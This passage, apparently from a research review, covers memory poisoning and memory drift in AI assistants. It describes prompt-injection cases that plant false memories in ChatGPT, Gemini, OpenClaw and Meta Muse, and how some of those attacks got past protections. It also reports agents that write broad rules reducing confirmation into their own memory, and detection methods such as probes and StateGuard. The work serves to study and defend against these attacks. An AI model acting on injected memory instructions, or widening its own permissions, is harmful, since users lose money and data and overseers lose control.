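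A service can instead check provenance, the record of the channel through which data reached the system. Xing and colleagues point out that a service could require each request to carry a token issued by its own site, which would have stopped their attacks. They also suggest that YouTube could ignore a view if the signal that the user had finished arrived much too soon after the start. Neither check depends on whether the click matches the user's tastes, so people with unusual tastes aren't penalized. But a service that requires the token can no longer learn from what people do on other sites.

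Zhang and colleagues recommend encrypting web pages, which makes it very hard to alter them on the way to the browser. They also suggest looking for many users at the same internet address who perform the same action. That might catch a compromised café router, but it could also flag a class of students watching the video their teacher assigned.

Provenance checks seem the most promising defence against the kind of pollution researchers have tested on real services. They would not stop a flatmate who uses the account, or the attack in *The Like Trap*, where every like comes from the user's own agent.

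### When the recommender is a language model

Recommenders built on language models read item descriptions and reviews as text, so an attacker can try to mislead them by altering that text. *GuardAgent* (2026) reports that fake interactions work less well on these recommenders, or apply only in part, while altered item text matters more. Misleading text about a product can affect everyone who might see it, so this attack is closer to fake-profile injection than to profile pollution. One form of robust training adds text and images so that the system relies less on clicks, but the added text can also be false.

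Some of these systems also keep a written memory from one recommendation to the next. According to *VirusCascade* (2026), most earlier attacks assume either fixed training data or a single exchange, so they can't exploit a memory that the system keeps revising. It cites one attack, DrunkAgent, that corrupts this memory and misleads the recommender over many rounds. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists reliable filtering of such memories as a defence researchers still need to develop. A false sentence in a written memory, such as "this user only buys from one brand", could by itself affect every later recommendation, whereas a false click is weighed with the rest of the user's history.

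## How does false content enter an assistant's memory of its user?

In most assistants, a language model selects what to store in memory. A written memory has no acceptance radius, so a completely false statement can be stored in a single step. An attacker could also change the memory gradually through many ordinary-looking exchanges, but one web page or email is often enough.

### From an email to an action

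*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an attack called GhostWriter. In its example, the attacker emails the user and claims that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant stores the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

The assistant first passes the user's request and the email to a language model as a single text. The software can mark where the email starts and ends, but the model follows these marks only because of its training, and it sometimes fails to. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which a language model follows instructions that someone has hidden in outside content, such as a web page or document. A notice about a new address may not need hidden instructions, since a good assistant should remember address changes anyway.

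The model then extracts a claim, so a message from an unknown sender becomes a short note that gives Anna's new address. The note leaves out who sent the message and whether anyone checked it. A note about a planted preference obscures its source even more, because it reads as though the user had stated the preference. For example, a shop's web page might get the assistant to record that the user likes the shop's products. Microsoft (2026) warns that an assistant treats such entries as the user's legitimate preferences from then on.

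For the next stage, storage, *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) distinguishes two designs. In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model that talks to the user can also write to memory. Other systems use a separate memory manager, such as Mem0, which observes the conversation and decides what to keep. It works separately, so by the time it runs, the system has already taken in the false content.

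The system may also merge the claim with older entries when storing it. A true note that Anna runs the accounts department and a false note of her new address could become one sentence. A background process that rewrites memories, like the one OpenAI introduced in 2026, could repeat this many times. Unless the system records where each part came from, nobody can later remove everything that came from one email.

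The system has to retrieve the note in a later conversation. Some systems give the model every stored memory, as Pulipaka and colleagues describe ChatGPT doing. Others pick the memories closest in meaning to the new request, or have another model choose. None of these methods brings back the email with the note, so the model can't see an odd sender or clumsy wording that might have made it suspicious.

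Finally, the user asks the assistant to send Anna an invoice, and it reports that it has done so. The user would have to check the address to notice anything wrong.

### Why the claim outlasts the page

Pulipaka and colleagues write the process as two equations. Let *M* be the stored memory and *U* the user's input, which includes any attached document. After the conversation, the memory becomes

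*M*′ = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*),

where *W* is whatever the system decides to write, and ∪ means that the system adds it to the existing memory. In a later session with a new input *U*′, the assistant's response is

*y* = *G*(*U*′, *R*(*U*′, *M*′)),

where *R* selects memories and *G* generates the response. The document belongs to *U*, so it appears in the first equation but not in the second. Its author can take it offline, and the user can forget having opened it, without any effect on *M*′.

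Entries also don't fade over time in these equations. Four real searches were enough to clear a false short-term interest on Google, but a hundred ordinary conversations won't remove Anna's false address. Real assistants revise their memories, but a later conversation can only correct the address if the subject comes up, and the user has no reason to mention it.

### Earlier attacks needed more access

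The first attacks of this kind targeted agents, assistants that carry out tasks in several steps using tools. AgentPoison (2024) showed that a few crafted records in an agent's memory could redirect what it did, but Pulipaka and colleagues point out that the attacker needed direct access to those records. MINJA (2025) did not need that access, but it relied on several exchanges with the agent. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists later attacks that required less of the attacker, including one that works through web pages the agent views and another whose planted memories stay dormant until the user raises a sensitive topic.

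### *Hidden in Memory*

Pulipaka and colleagues tested an attacker who controls only a document that the user shares with the assistant. The attacker can't see the model, its memory or the later conversation. The attack also had to use one pattern that would work with many documents and false claims. An automated search found the pattern by trying candidates and learning from the failures.

The test set had 700 pairs, each with a document and a false claim about the user. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings, computer code and financial transcripts. In 500 pairs, the claim concerned things that would affect conversation, such as the user's preferences or beliefs. In the other 200, it concerned how the assistant should use tools or carry out tasks. An attempt counted as a success only if another language model judged that the stored memory had the meaning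 the attacker intended.

The team tested later sessions separately, so that even a model that rarely stored false claims would face enough of them. It placed 400 false memories among harmless ones and started a new conversation or agent task without the original document. Half of the requests concerned a topic related to the false memory.

The table covers the design in which the model writes its own memories. The last two columns give the share of later sessions on a related topic in which a false memory, once retrieved, influenced the assistant.

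| Model | Stored a false preference or belief | Stored a false claim about tasks | Used it in conversation | Used it in an agent task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

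How well a model resists storing false claims seems to be separate from how well it resists using them. The two GPT models stored nearly everything but were the least likely to let a false preference affect a conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored far fewer false claims, especially about tasks, and often refused openly where other models silently ignored the attempt. But once a false claim about a task was in its memory and came up again, Claude acted on it 60% of the time.

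When another model chose the memories, it retrieved the false memory for 90% to 98% of related requests but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Even after retrieval, a false memory affected at most 17% of sessions on unrelated topics. This makes the attack harder to notice, because the false memory rarely comes up until the user asks about its subject, and then it looks like useful background.

Pulipaka and colleagues also measured how often the attack succeeded at every stage. On related topics, it did so in 41% to 74% of conversations and 3% to 66% of agent tasks, depending on the model. The 3% is almost certainly Claude's, since an attack can't succeed more often than the model stores the claim. On unrelated topics, the rate never exceeded 5%.

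These figures are for a single later session, but the memory remains for the next one. With GPT-5.5, a stored false preference had a 92% chance of being retrieved in a related conversation and, once retrieved, a 54% chance of being used, so the chance of both was about 50%. If the outcomes were independent, there would be a 94% chance that the false preference was used in at least one of four related conversations. They probably aren't independent, so the true figure is likely to be lower, though still above 50%.

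The software around the model greatly affected how much false content was stored. With a separate memory manager, the share of false preferences stored fell to between 14% and 86%. GPT-5.5 also stored fewer false claims when the team ran it with the kind of set-up that Claude or Gemini uses. Claude stayed fairly resistant to false claims about tasks even in more permissive set-ups, and the team thinks this resistance may come from its safety training.

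A cruder attack, tested for comparison, placed the false claim in an invented user review. It succeeded at most 4.2% of the time on Claude and the GPT models, but 79% of the time on DeepSeek. The GPT models' near-perfect resistance to this attack was a very poor predictor of their resistance to the optimised one. The same caution probably applies to Claude's low figures.

Most of these tests used copies of the products' set-ups, so the team also tried some attacks that had already succeeded by hand on the public websites. They worked in 24 of 25 cases on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. The products therefore had no extra protection that reliably stopped these attacks. But the figures don't measure how often an attack would work on the real products, because the team chose only successful ones.

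### Signs inside the model

When a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Pulipaka and colleagues averaged the activations for each document and trained a small program, called a probe, on the averages to separate poisoned documents from clean ones. They scored the probe on the scale Mao and colleagues used for detectors of fake users, where guessing scores 0.5.

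The best single-layer probes scored between 0.93 and 0.99 across six models, and 125 training documents were enough to score above 0.95. The signal was strongest in the middle and later layers. The team takes this as a sign that the probes detect how the model processes the attempt to write to memory, not just unusual words in the text.

Successful attacks also received more of the model's attention, a measure of how strongly each part of a text influences the processing of the rest. In Qwen 3.6 35B, attention to the attack averaged 1.4 when it succeeded and 0.8 when it failed, on a common scale. But GPT-OSS-20B gave the attacks noticeable attention and stored no false memories in a limited test, so attention alone wasn't enough for an attack to succeed.

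A probe trained on one model performed near chance on another, scoring between 0.48 and 0.54. Rotating one model's activations to line up with the other's raised the scores to between 0.74 and 0.85. Different models therefore seem to process these attacks in partly similar ways.

The probes look useful for a company that runs its own model, but a developer who rents a model usually can't see its activations. Even a score of 0.95 could mean many false alarms if manipulation attempts are rare, as with filters for rare fake accounts. And because the probes were trained to recognise attempts to manipulate memory, not false statements, they might miss an email that gives a wrong address without any hidden instructions.

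### False memories in ChatGPT and Gemini

Security researchers had written false memories into deployed products two years before these experiments. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* (2024), Johann Rehberger tried to plant false memories in ChatGPT's new memory through a document in a connected Google Drive, an uploaded image and a web page. The document and the image worked. The web page failed at first, apparently because OpenAI had added some protection to browsing, and later worked only some of the time.

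Rehberger could create dozens of false memories at once, or make ChatGPT delete all the real ones. The main sign to the user was a small "Memory updated" message. Each stored memory had a date, but it wasn't the date ChatGPT had added the memory, so it was little help in tracing the memory to its source. Rehberger reported the problem in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability.

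OpenAI reacted differently when a false memory leaked data. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* (2024) describes a stored instruction that made the ChatGPT app for Mac send all later conversations to an outside server. OpenAI closed that leak in September 2024, but websites and documents could still write memories. The fix protects the user's private data but doesn't prevent harm from a false preference, which affects the assistant's ordinary answers.

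OpenAI also had a separate model read web pages for ChatGPT, and that model had no access to the user's memories. In *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, the security company Tenable reports that this separation failed because a page could get the browsing model to include instructions in its reply, which the main model then followed. Tenable first contacted OpenAI in December 2024, and OpenAI had not fixed the problem when Tenable published the advisory.

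Google's Gemini generally avoids sensitive actions, apparently including changes to memory, while it processes outside content. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025) describes an attack that bypassed this restriction. Instructions hidden in a document took effect only after the user's next ordinary reply, so Gemini treated the memory change as the user's own request. Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low, and the post records no fix.

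In the attacks on ChatGPT's browsing and on Gemini, the system had a rule against trusting outside content, but the content reached memory through a source the system did trust. For ChatGPT, that source was its own browsing model, and for Gemini it was the user. A provenance check that covers only the last step before storage would miss both attacks.

Techzine reports that Google stopped an earlier attack by restricting how Gemini displays links, which cut off the leak, but took no further steps against the underlying injection problem. Researchers quoted in Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) later demonstrated 14 attacks on Gemini assistants through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. Permanent memory poisoning was one of their five categories of attack.

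### Businesses that write themselves into memory

The attackers described so far were researchers, but Microsoft's 2026 report describes ordinary businesses trying something similar for advertising. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security team examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different attempts by 31 companies, in fields that included health, finance and law. Free tools make such links easy to produce, and some companies market the technique as a way to improve a site's visibility in AI answers.

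The attempts typically used a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. The button opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in, which also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The text appears where the user would normally type, so the assistant has good reason to treat it as the user's own. Protection against instructions hidden in web pages may not help, because the assistant may not have opened any page yet.

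Microsoft counted attempts rather than successful changes to memory, and it notes that their effect varied between assistants and over time. The report therefore shows that businesses want to change what assistants remember, but not how many people's assistants they have changed. A successful entry could also help strangers who post comments on the company's site, because Microsoft warns that an assistant that trusts a site may also trust the comments there.

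Microsoft lists protections for its Copilot assistant that include filters for known attack patterns, a separation between the user's instructions and outside content, and a page where users can view and delete memories. It also says that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

### When the assistant can act

A false memory can make a chatbot give a bad answer, which the user may still question, but an assistant with access to email, files and payments can act on the memory before anyone reads its output. Connected accounts also give attackers another way to introduce false content, since anyone who knows the user's email address can send text to the inbox.

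*ZombieAgent*, from the security company Radware, combined the two in ChatGPT. After the user shared a malicious file, ChatGPT stored an instruction to find the attacker's email in the user's mailbox and follow it whenever the user wrote a message. The attacker could then send new instructions by email without changing the memory again. OpenAI had tried to prevent such combinations by blocking memory in any chat that had already used a connected account, but Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and open the mailbox afterwards.

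Radware also changed a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. It reported the flaws in September 2025, and Radware and SecurityWeek date OpenAI's fix to 16 December. ChatGPT's memory can now draw on connected apps, so OpenAI seems to be linking the two more closely.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) tested personal agents that handle a user's email. The attacker sent one email and received no feedback. To succeed, the attack had to plant a false memory, keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply to the user, and change what the agent did later. It met all three conditions in 87.5% of 56 test cases on the agent OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code tools and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

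That second figure is striking because the same Claude model stored only 6.5% of the false claims about tasks in *Hidden in Memory*. The two studies differ in the attack, the kinds of false memory and the software around the model, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat resistance as a fixed property of a model.

An attacker may be able to change stored memories directly, without going through the update rule. Meta's Muse, a personal agent launched in September 2026, works through a user's online accounts and can make purchases. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports a laboratory demonstration by the security firm NebuSec, in which a web page the agent opened could copy and alter stored memories without prompting the user. NebuSec then used flaws in the agent's browser and operating system to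 take over the user's cloud computer, including the store of passwords for connected accounts. NebuSec says Muse's team has fixed every weakness it reported, but Meta hasn't publicly confirmed this.

In the Muse attack, software flaws gave the attacker access to the memory itself, which is like being able to overwrite the file that holds a face template. A stricter rule about what an assistant may remember wouldn't have prevented this, and a record of where each memory came from would help only if the attacker couldn't alter that record too.

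## Can an assistant's memory drift through many harmless-looking exchanges?

An assistant's memory can also change gradually, rather than in a single step like the false entries described so far. This can happen without an attacker, through conversations in which no message looks dangerous. Suppose a user tells an assistant not to ask before renaming files. If the assistant stores this as a general dislike of being asked, it may later handle a payment without asking.

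Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of change in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, using the personal agent OpenClaw, which keeps its long-term memory in text files it can edit. The individual updates look as acceptable as those in adversarial drift, but the change isn't adversarial because nobody chose the state that the memory moves towards.

### Twenty-four ordinary messages

GPT-5.4 drafted 70 conversations, which the researchers checked and turned into fixed scripts. The scripts cover seven patterns, such as a gradual loss of confirmation questions or a growing use of old context. Each pattern appears in both English and Chinese and in five kinds of everyday help, including scheduling and communication. Each conversation has 24 user messages.

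For comparison, the team made four more versions of each conversation, each with one planted instruction that appeared to come from a tool, an old log, a recommended add-on skill or a web page. The team ran each of the resulting 350 conversations three times with each of four language models, resetting the agent's memory after every run.

The result is a Harm Score, which compares the memory files before and after a conversation. It searches the added text for phrases that suggest three kinds of change:

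- Authorization: the agent needs less permission before it acts.
- Tool use: the agent may use more tools, or keep retrying after a failure.
- Unchecked autonomy: the agent may guess what the user wants or go beyond the request.

Each kind gets a severity from 0 to 3, written *A*, *T* and *U*, and the score for a file is

weight × (*A* + *T* + *U*) / 3.

The main memory, the agent's standing instructions and its tool settings each have a weight of 3. Files such as the user profile have a weight of 2, and short-term notes have a weight of 1. The total is the sum of the contributions from all changed files, and the main memory file can contribute at most 9.

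| Model | Routine chat only | With planted tool message | With planted log summary | With planted skill recommendation | With planted web content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.52 | 4.64 | 4.34 | 4.57 | 4.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.03 | 5.96 | 5.65 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.66 | 7.06 | 5.73 | 6.73 | 5.90 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.90 | 3.66 | 4.80 | 4.96 | 4.43 |

The routine messages seem to account for nearly all of the measured harm. In six of the 16 comparisons, the score was lower with the planted instruction than with the routine chat alone, and in 13 of the 16, the difference was smaller than the standard deviation of the routine score. For every model, one of the four planted versions scored highest, but the highest of four scores will often exceed the routine score by chance.

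This doesn't show that slow drift is as harmful as a single-step attack, because every version with a planted instruction also contained the whole routine chat. A fair comparison would put the same instruction into an otherwise neutral conversation, which the benchmark doesn't include.

Most of the risky edits were in the main memory file and the folder of short-term notes. The user profile, the standing instructions and the tool settings came next. The effect of language varied by model. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.23 in English and 3.82 in Chinese, while Kimi and Grok scored higher in Chinese. The score uses a separate phrase list for each language, which may explain part of the gap.

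### How routine were the chats?

Xu and colleagues publish one conversation in full. The user is preparing for a team meeting and, in the second message, asks the agent to do small tasks without checking each time. The user soon asks it to make this the default, and later to write its defaults down. By the end, MiniMax M2.7 had added 69 lines to the main memory file, which received the maximum score of 9.

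A user who repeatedly asks for less checking is requesting most of the change that follows. The script-writing instructions allowed the messages to reflect the drift under test, so the scores mainly show that an agent will turn such requests into standing rules. They are much weaker evidence about conversations in which nobody mentions checking. The rules may still be a problem, because the agent could later apply them to something more serious than the meeting notes and expense forms the user was talking about.

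A more realistic test started with 50 harmless conversations from two public collections of real chats. Each conversation was expanded to 24 messages and run in the same way. The scores were lower than for the scripted chats, but all four models still made some risky edits. This is better evidence, although only the starting point of each conversation was real.

The Harm Score also measures what the agent wrote, not what it did afterwards. Seven doctoral students judged 40 of the edits, and the score caught 87% of those a majority considered risky, but it also often flagged edits they considered minor. Nobody tested whether an agent with a score of 9 goes on to make an unauthorized payment. Because the team reset the memory after each run, the scores cover only one conversation, not the weeks of use over which a real memory would drift.

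### Why no attacker is needed

An assistant has to decide which remarks describe its user in general, and the wording often doesn't make this clear. *HabitusMem* (2026) gives the example of a gift for a friend, which reveals little about the buyer's own taste. It points out that memories usually store a claim without the evidence for it. A preference the user confirmed many times then looks the same as something mentioned once, and an instruction for one occasion looks like a standing wish.

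Recommenders have a similar problem. According to *Prediction Is Not Memory* (2026), a recommender can correctly predict a person's next action and still distort the person's long-term profile by recording that action, if it isn't typical of what the person will want later.

Language models also add their own guesses. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set tasks such as choosing a birthday present or describing the person's flat. Another model then judged every claim about the person. Depending on the model, between 35% and 49% of the claims were stereotypes or inventions with no support in the three facts. The share rose from 27% for presents to 59% for flats. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 95% of 400 sampled claims.

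A guess made in a single answer does lasting damage only if the system stores it. In a small follow-up, Sun and colleagues had the models update a written profile over eight rounds of conversation. Nine of the 12 added guesses at a roughly steady rate, about 5 to 15 per round. The five that accumulated guesses fastest removed only 0.4% to 5% of earlier ones, while two others replaced most of theirs. However, the test covered only two fictional people, and the researchers told the models to preserve existing entries. It shows that guesses can accumulate, but the rate in a real product could be very different.

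An update rule could catch some of these errors by rejecting doubtful entries, but *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) concludes that agents seldom reject memory updates. It found that OpenClaw accepted between 87.5% and 100% of planted changes to its stored knowledge, depending on the model. An agent that accepts so many planted changes is unlikely to question its own summary of a friendly conversation.

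### What a search for malicious text misses

A filter that looks for suspicious wording finds little in a routine chat. Xu and colleagues tested one that measures how statistically unusual the added text is and reverses edits above a threshold. It missed 90% to 96% of the risky edits, and the Harm Scores hardly fell. With GPT-5.4, for example, the average went from 5.53 to 5.17.

After each exchange, their own defence, StateGuard, gives the changed lines to another language model, which judges whether they could make the agent's future behaviour less safe. If so, StateGuard restores the earlier text. The team tried one auditing model and a majority vote among three. They also compared a general question about future harm with a more specific one about the three kinds of change in the Harm Score.

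With three auditors and the specific question, the average Harm Score fell to between 0.03 and 0.14, and StateGuard missed 4% to 5% of risky edits. The general question also worked well, so the result doesn't depend entirely on giving the auditors the criteria used for the score. Auditing cost less than half a US cent per run.

StateGuard's low Harm Scores come with a very high rate of false alarms. It wrongly reversed between 48% and 61% of harmless edits across the different set-ups. A system that reversed every edit would also bring the Harm Score to zero, so the low scores mean little without the false-alarm rate. A personal assistant that forgets half of what it should remember isn't much use. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful edits instead. This would preserve more genuine changes, but users who have just asked for fewer interruptions may approve the edits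 without reading them.

Checking edits one at a time can also miss entries that are harmless alone but harmful together. Suppose the assistant's memory contains one note that the user doesn't want questions about small purchases, and another that anything under £200 is small. Each is reasonable, but together they let the assistant spend £199 without asking.

Attackers can exploit this. Pan and colleagues describe MemCollusion, a 2026 attack on OpenClaw that combines individually harmless pieces of memory into something harmful. *MemIncept*, also from 2026, uses a set of harmless-looking requests whose effects on an agent's memory reinforce each other. It presents this as a way around the trade-off earlier attackers faced between making memory entries effective and making them look harmless.

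Dangerous combinations of entries are much harder to find than dangerous single entries. A memory with 100 entries has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, too many for an auditor to examine after every update. Even a test of how the memory affects the assistant's behavior may miss a dangerous combination if the test changes one entry at a time, a limitation Pan and colleagues acknowledge in their own detector. Restricting what untrusted entries can influence may work better than judging their text, and in *ZoneClaw* (2026) such a restriction held even when the attacker split a claim across several entries.

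### When the assistant rewrites its own notes

Memory can change even when nothing new enters it. Many systems shorten or merge old entries to save space, and each rewrite can lose details. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls the result summarization drift. In its example, an agent that handles 50 exchanges a day has 350 after a week, and these have gone through at least three rounds of summarization. The agent is left with a generic version of events that fails in unusual cases.

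Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, illustrate how gradual drift could distort a user profile. In their invented example, a liking for mildly spicy food becomes a liking for spicy food, then a love of very spicy food, with each version close to the previous one, until the assistant recommends something the user can't eat. The paper reports no experiments.

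The best measurements come from memories about tasks rather than people. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. They then had it write down general lessons from the correct solutions and revise its notes after each puzzle. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles when using these notes. When it instead wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it solved every puzzle, even after 50 repetitions.

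Both methods used the same correct information, so the damage came from the repeated rewriting. In a larger test with 33 puzzles and ten runs, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 55.1% after one round and 38.5% after ten.

Better models delay the problem but don't remove it. The team let four recent models manage their own memories for 400 steps, and the table shows the percentage of puzzles they solved.

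| Model | No memory | Best result with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four improved at first and then declined, though Claude still did better with its memory than without it. The researchers identify several causes, one of which is that a summary often drops the conditions under which a lesson applies. The same can happen in a user profile, where "Don't ask about small tasks" can lose the word "small".

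*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when systems shortened long conversations by rewriting them, they kept on average only 17% of the constraints users had set. It also reports that in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, merging memories preserved a claim but dropped the source's limits on how to use it. Routine rewriting and merging can therefore make a cautious note seem more authoritative.

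How quickly the errors grow is less clear. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that they grow faster than linearly with the number of rewrites, because a stored mistake affects which memories the system retrieves for its next summary. If the system keeps the original records and can return to them, the error should stay roughly level. The paper notes that common memory benchmarks don't measure how error changes with repeated rewrites.

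Some evidence also weighs against rapid compounding. In *KVUse* (2026), a language model wrote profiles of book buyers and updated them repeatedly, either by a standard method or by a faster one that reused earlier computations. Another model compared the two methods' profiles 640 times. The profiles overlapped only partly in 5.6% of the pairs and were mostly different in none, and the differences didn't build up over successive updates. But the test didn't check the profiles against what the buyers actually liked, so it wouldn't reveal a taste that both methods exaggerated in the same way.

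### How much of the centroid model still applies?

Kloft and Laskov's centroid model limits how far a single update can move the reference, but a text memory has no such limit. Deleting the word "not" can reverse a rule, so an attacker may need only one update.

The limit set by the attacker's share of the data doesn't apply here either, because an assistant doesn't average its notes. It may retrieve one false sentence and follow it, however many true sentences it has stored about other things. In this respect, a text memory is more like the face recognition systems that compare a new picture with the nearest stored sample.

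Lam and colleagues try to restore a measure of distance. They convert the memory and a complete record of the original conversations into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and define drift as

*δ* = 1 − cosine similarity.

Drift is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and can't exceed 2. If each update adds at most *ε* to the drift, the total after *T* updates is at most *Tε*. If the system corrects its memory against the original record every *N* updates, the limit falls to about *Nε*, plus any error that the correction leaves behind. With *ε* = 0.01, the first limit reaches 10 after 1,000 updates, which is useless because drift can't exceed 2 anyway. Correcting the memory every 20 updates keeps the drift to about 0.2, plus any remaining error.

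This has the same form as the older results, in which displacement grows steadily with each update unless something ties the reference to a fixed point. But Kloft and Laskov could calculate the largest step from the update rule, whereas Lam and colleagues have to assume it. Checking that each version of a memory is close to the previous one would not justify that assumption, because cosine distances don't add up like ordinary distances. Two 45-degree turns in the same direction each have a cosine distance of 0.29, but together they make a right angle, which has a distance of 1.

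The measure may also miss important changes. Many systems would probably place "ask before paying" and "never ask before paying" close together because they share a subject and most of their words, although they have opposite effects. A long, harmless account of a holiday could move the memory much further.

Two parts of the older theory seem to carry over. First, errors can build on each other when a system interprets new data through a reference that earlier data have changed. Zhang, Lin and colleagues suggest this happened in their puzzles, where early mistakes in the notes became the starting point for later ones. Second, consistent errors do more damage than random ones. In the routine chats, nearly every request pushed towards less checking, and few people ask an assistant to interrupt them more often.

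Keeping everything has a drawback for an assistant's memory, as it does for a centroid. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that memories that only added entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed, while systems that withdrew contradicted entries stayed accurate. The original records are therefore more useful as a source for corrections than as the memory itself.

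Even then, returning to the record corrects only the mistakes the assistant made when summarising. If the record includes a false email, the correction will restore the email's claim. The record of a routine chat would confirm that the user asked for fewer questions, but it wouldn't show how broadly the user meant the request to apply.

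## Can a system tell a change of mind from a false update?

Suppose an assistant has learned that its user likes detailed technical explanations. Six weeks later, it finds a sentence saying that the user now wants short summaries without code. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) gives four possible explanations. The user may have moved into management. The user may want short answers for daily team meetings but still want detail when reviewing a design. The remark may have been sarcasm after a long answer. Or someone may have planted the sentence in a document, hoping the assistant will start pasting in code without reviewing it.

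The words are the same in all four cases, but the right update differs. A new job should replace the old preference, and the meetings should add an exception to it. Sarcasm and planted text should leave the preference unchanged. CAPTURE is a memory system trained to choose among these updates. Its designers also prove a limit on what simpler rules can achieve.

### A limit on simple rules

Many systems judge a new claim by the channel it came through and by how long ago the system last stored or confirmed the belief that the claim contradicts.

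Let *d* be the largest gap that any rule using only these two clues can achieve between the share of genuine changes it accepts and the share of false claims it accepts. Statisticians call this the total variation distance. It is 1 if the clues separate genuine from false claims perfectly, and 0 if they are useless. The attacker picks the imitation that makes *d* as small as possible. Since no rule can achieve a larger gap than *d*, every such rule satisfies

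share of false claims accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − *d*.

For example, suppose half of all genuine changes come straight from the user and the rest come through documents and summaries. An attacker gets 20% of false claims labelled as the user's own words, and recency doesn't help distinguish false claims from genuine changes. Then *d* is 0.3, and the two error rates must add up to at least 70%. A rule that accepts only the user's own words reaches this limit, accepting 20% of the false claims and rejecting 50% of the genuine changes. No other rule of this kind can accept 20% of false claims and reject fewer than half of the genuine changes. A stricter rule accepts fewer false claims but rejects more genuine changes, much as a biometric system's update weight helps both the owner and the attacker.

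The proof assumes that the attacker can see the conversation with its timestamps and source labels, knows how the defence works, and can choose the timing, channel and wording of a false claim. It also assumes that the attacker can't log in as the user or tamper with the user's answers to the assistant's questions. A change counts as genuine only if the user expresses it at the time or confirms it later, so the theory doesn't cover changes that the user never mentions.

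Hossain and colleagues also assume that attacks don't affect what genuine changes look like. This leaves out attackers who want to hide a real change, which researchers had already studied in other kinds of data. *Adversarially robust change point detection* (2021) tests statistical methods against false data that creates spurious changes or conceals real ones. The more robust methods located real changes less precisely. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) warns that a small amount of false data during a genuine change can significantly slow a system's adaptation.

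The CAPTURE team measured *d* on 480 pairs of genuine and false claims, matched by topic, kind of belief and position in the conversation. They found that *d* was about 0.335, so the two error rates had to total at least about 66%. A source filter, which accepts only what arrives on the user's channel, accepted 20.8% of the false claims and rejected 45.6% of the genuine changes. These errors total 66.4%, which is roughly the minimum, so also using recency would hardly have helped in this sample. The team cautions that this doesn't prove the filter is the best such rule in general. The measurement also covers only one attacker, and an attacker who imitated genuine changes better would lower *d* and raise the minimum.

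A separate program that read the whole conversation history did much better on held-out pairs, with error rates that summed to about 33%. A history can show, for instance, whether the user recently revised the same belief or has made similar switches before. But imitation can still fool such a program, because the same inequality applies to rules that read the history, with a *d* that depends on how well an attacker can imitate all of it.

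### How CAPTURE updates its memory

A language model first extracts any claim about the user from each message or document and notes how widely and for how long the claim seems to apply. About seven in ten messages and documents contain no such claim. A trained network, called the gate, then chooses one of six actions: keep the existing belief, add a new one, narrow the old one to a particular setting, replace it, quarantine the claim, or ask the user.

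The memory has three layers, and the system's confidence in an entry falls at a different rate in each. The table shows how much confidence would remain after nine days without confirmation, using only the fixed rates the team chose. The gate's estimate adjusts these figures.

| Layer | What it holds | Confidence left after nine days |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Values that change over months | 91% |
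| Contextual | Preferences for one subject or project | 41% |
| Passing | Goals for one session | 1% |

CAPTURE replaces a stable belief only after at least two confident statements on the user's channel in separate sessions, or three in one session. A remark about a weekend project therefore can't overwrite its stored belief about someone's profession.

Interviews about AI companions suggest that people want something like this. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one participant said a week was long enough to remember a temporary mood, and others objected when a companion turned a single experience into a fixed personality label. After a week, an entry in CAPTURE's passing layer would keep about 3% of its confidence.

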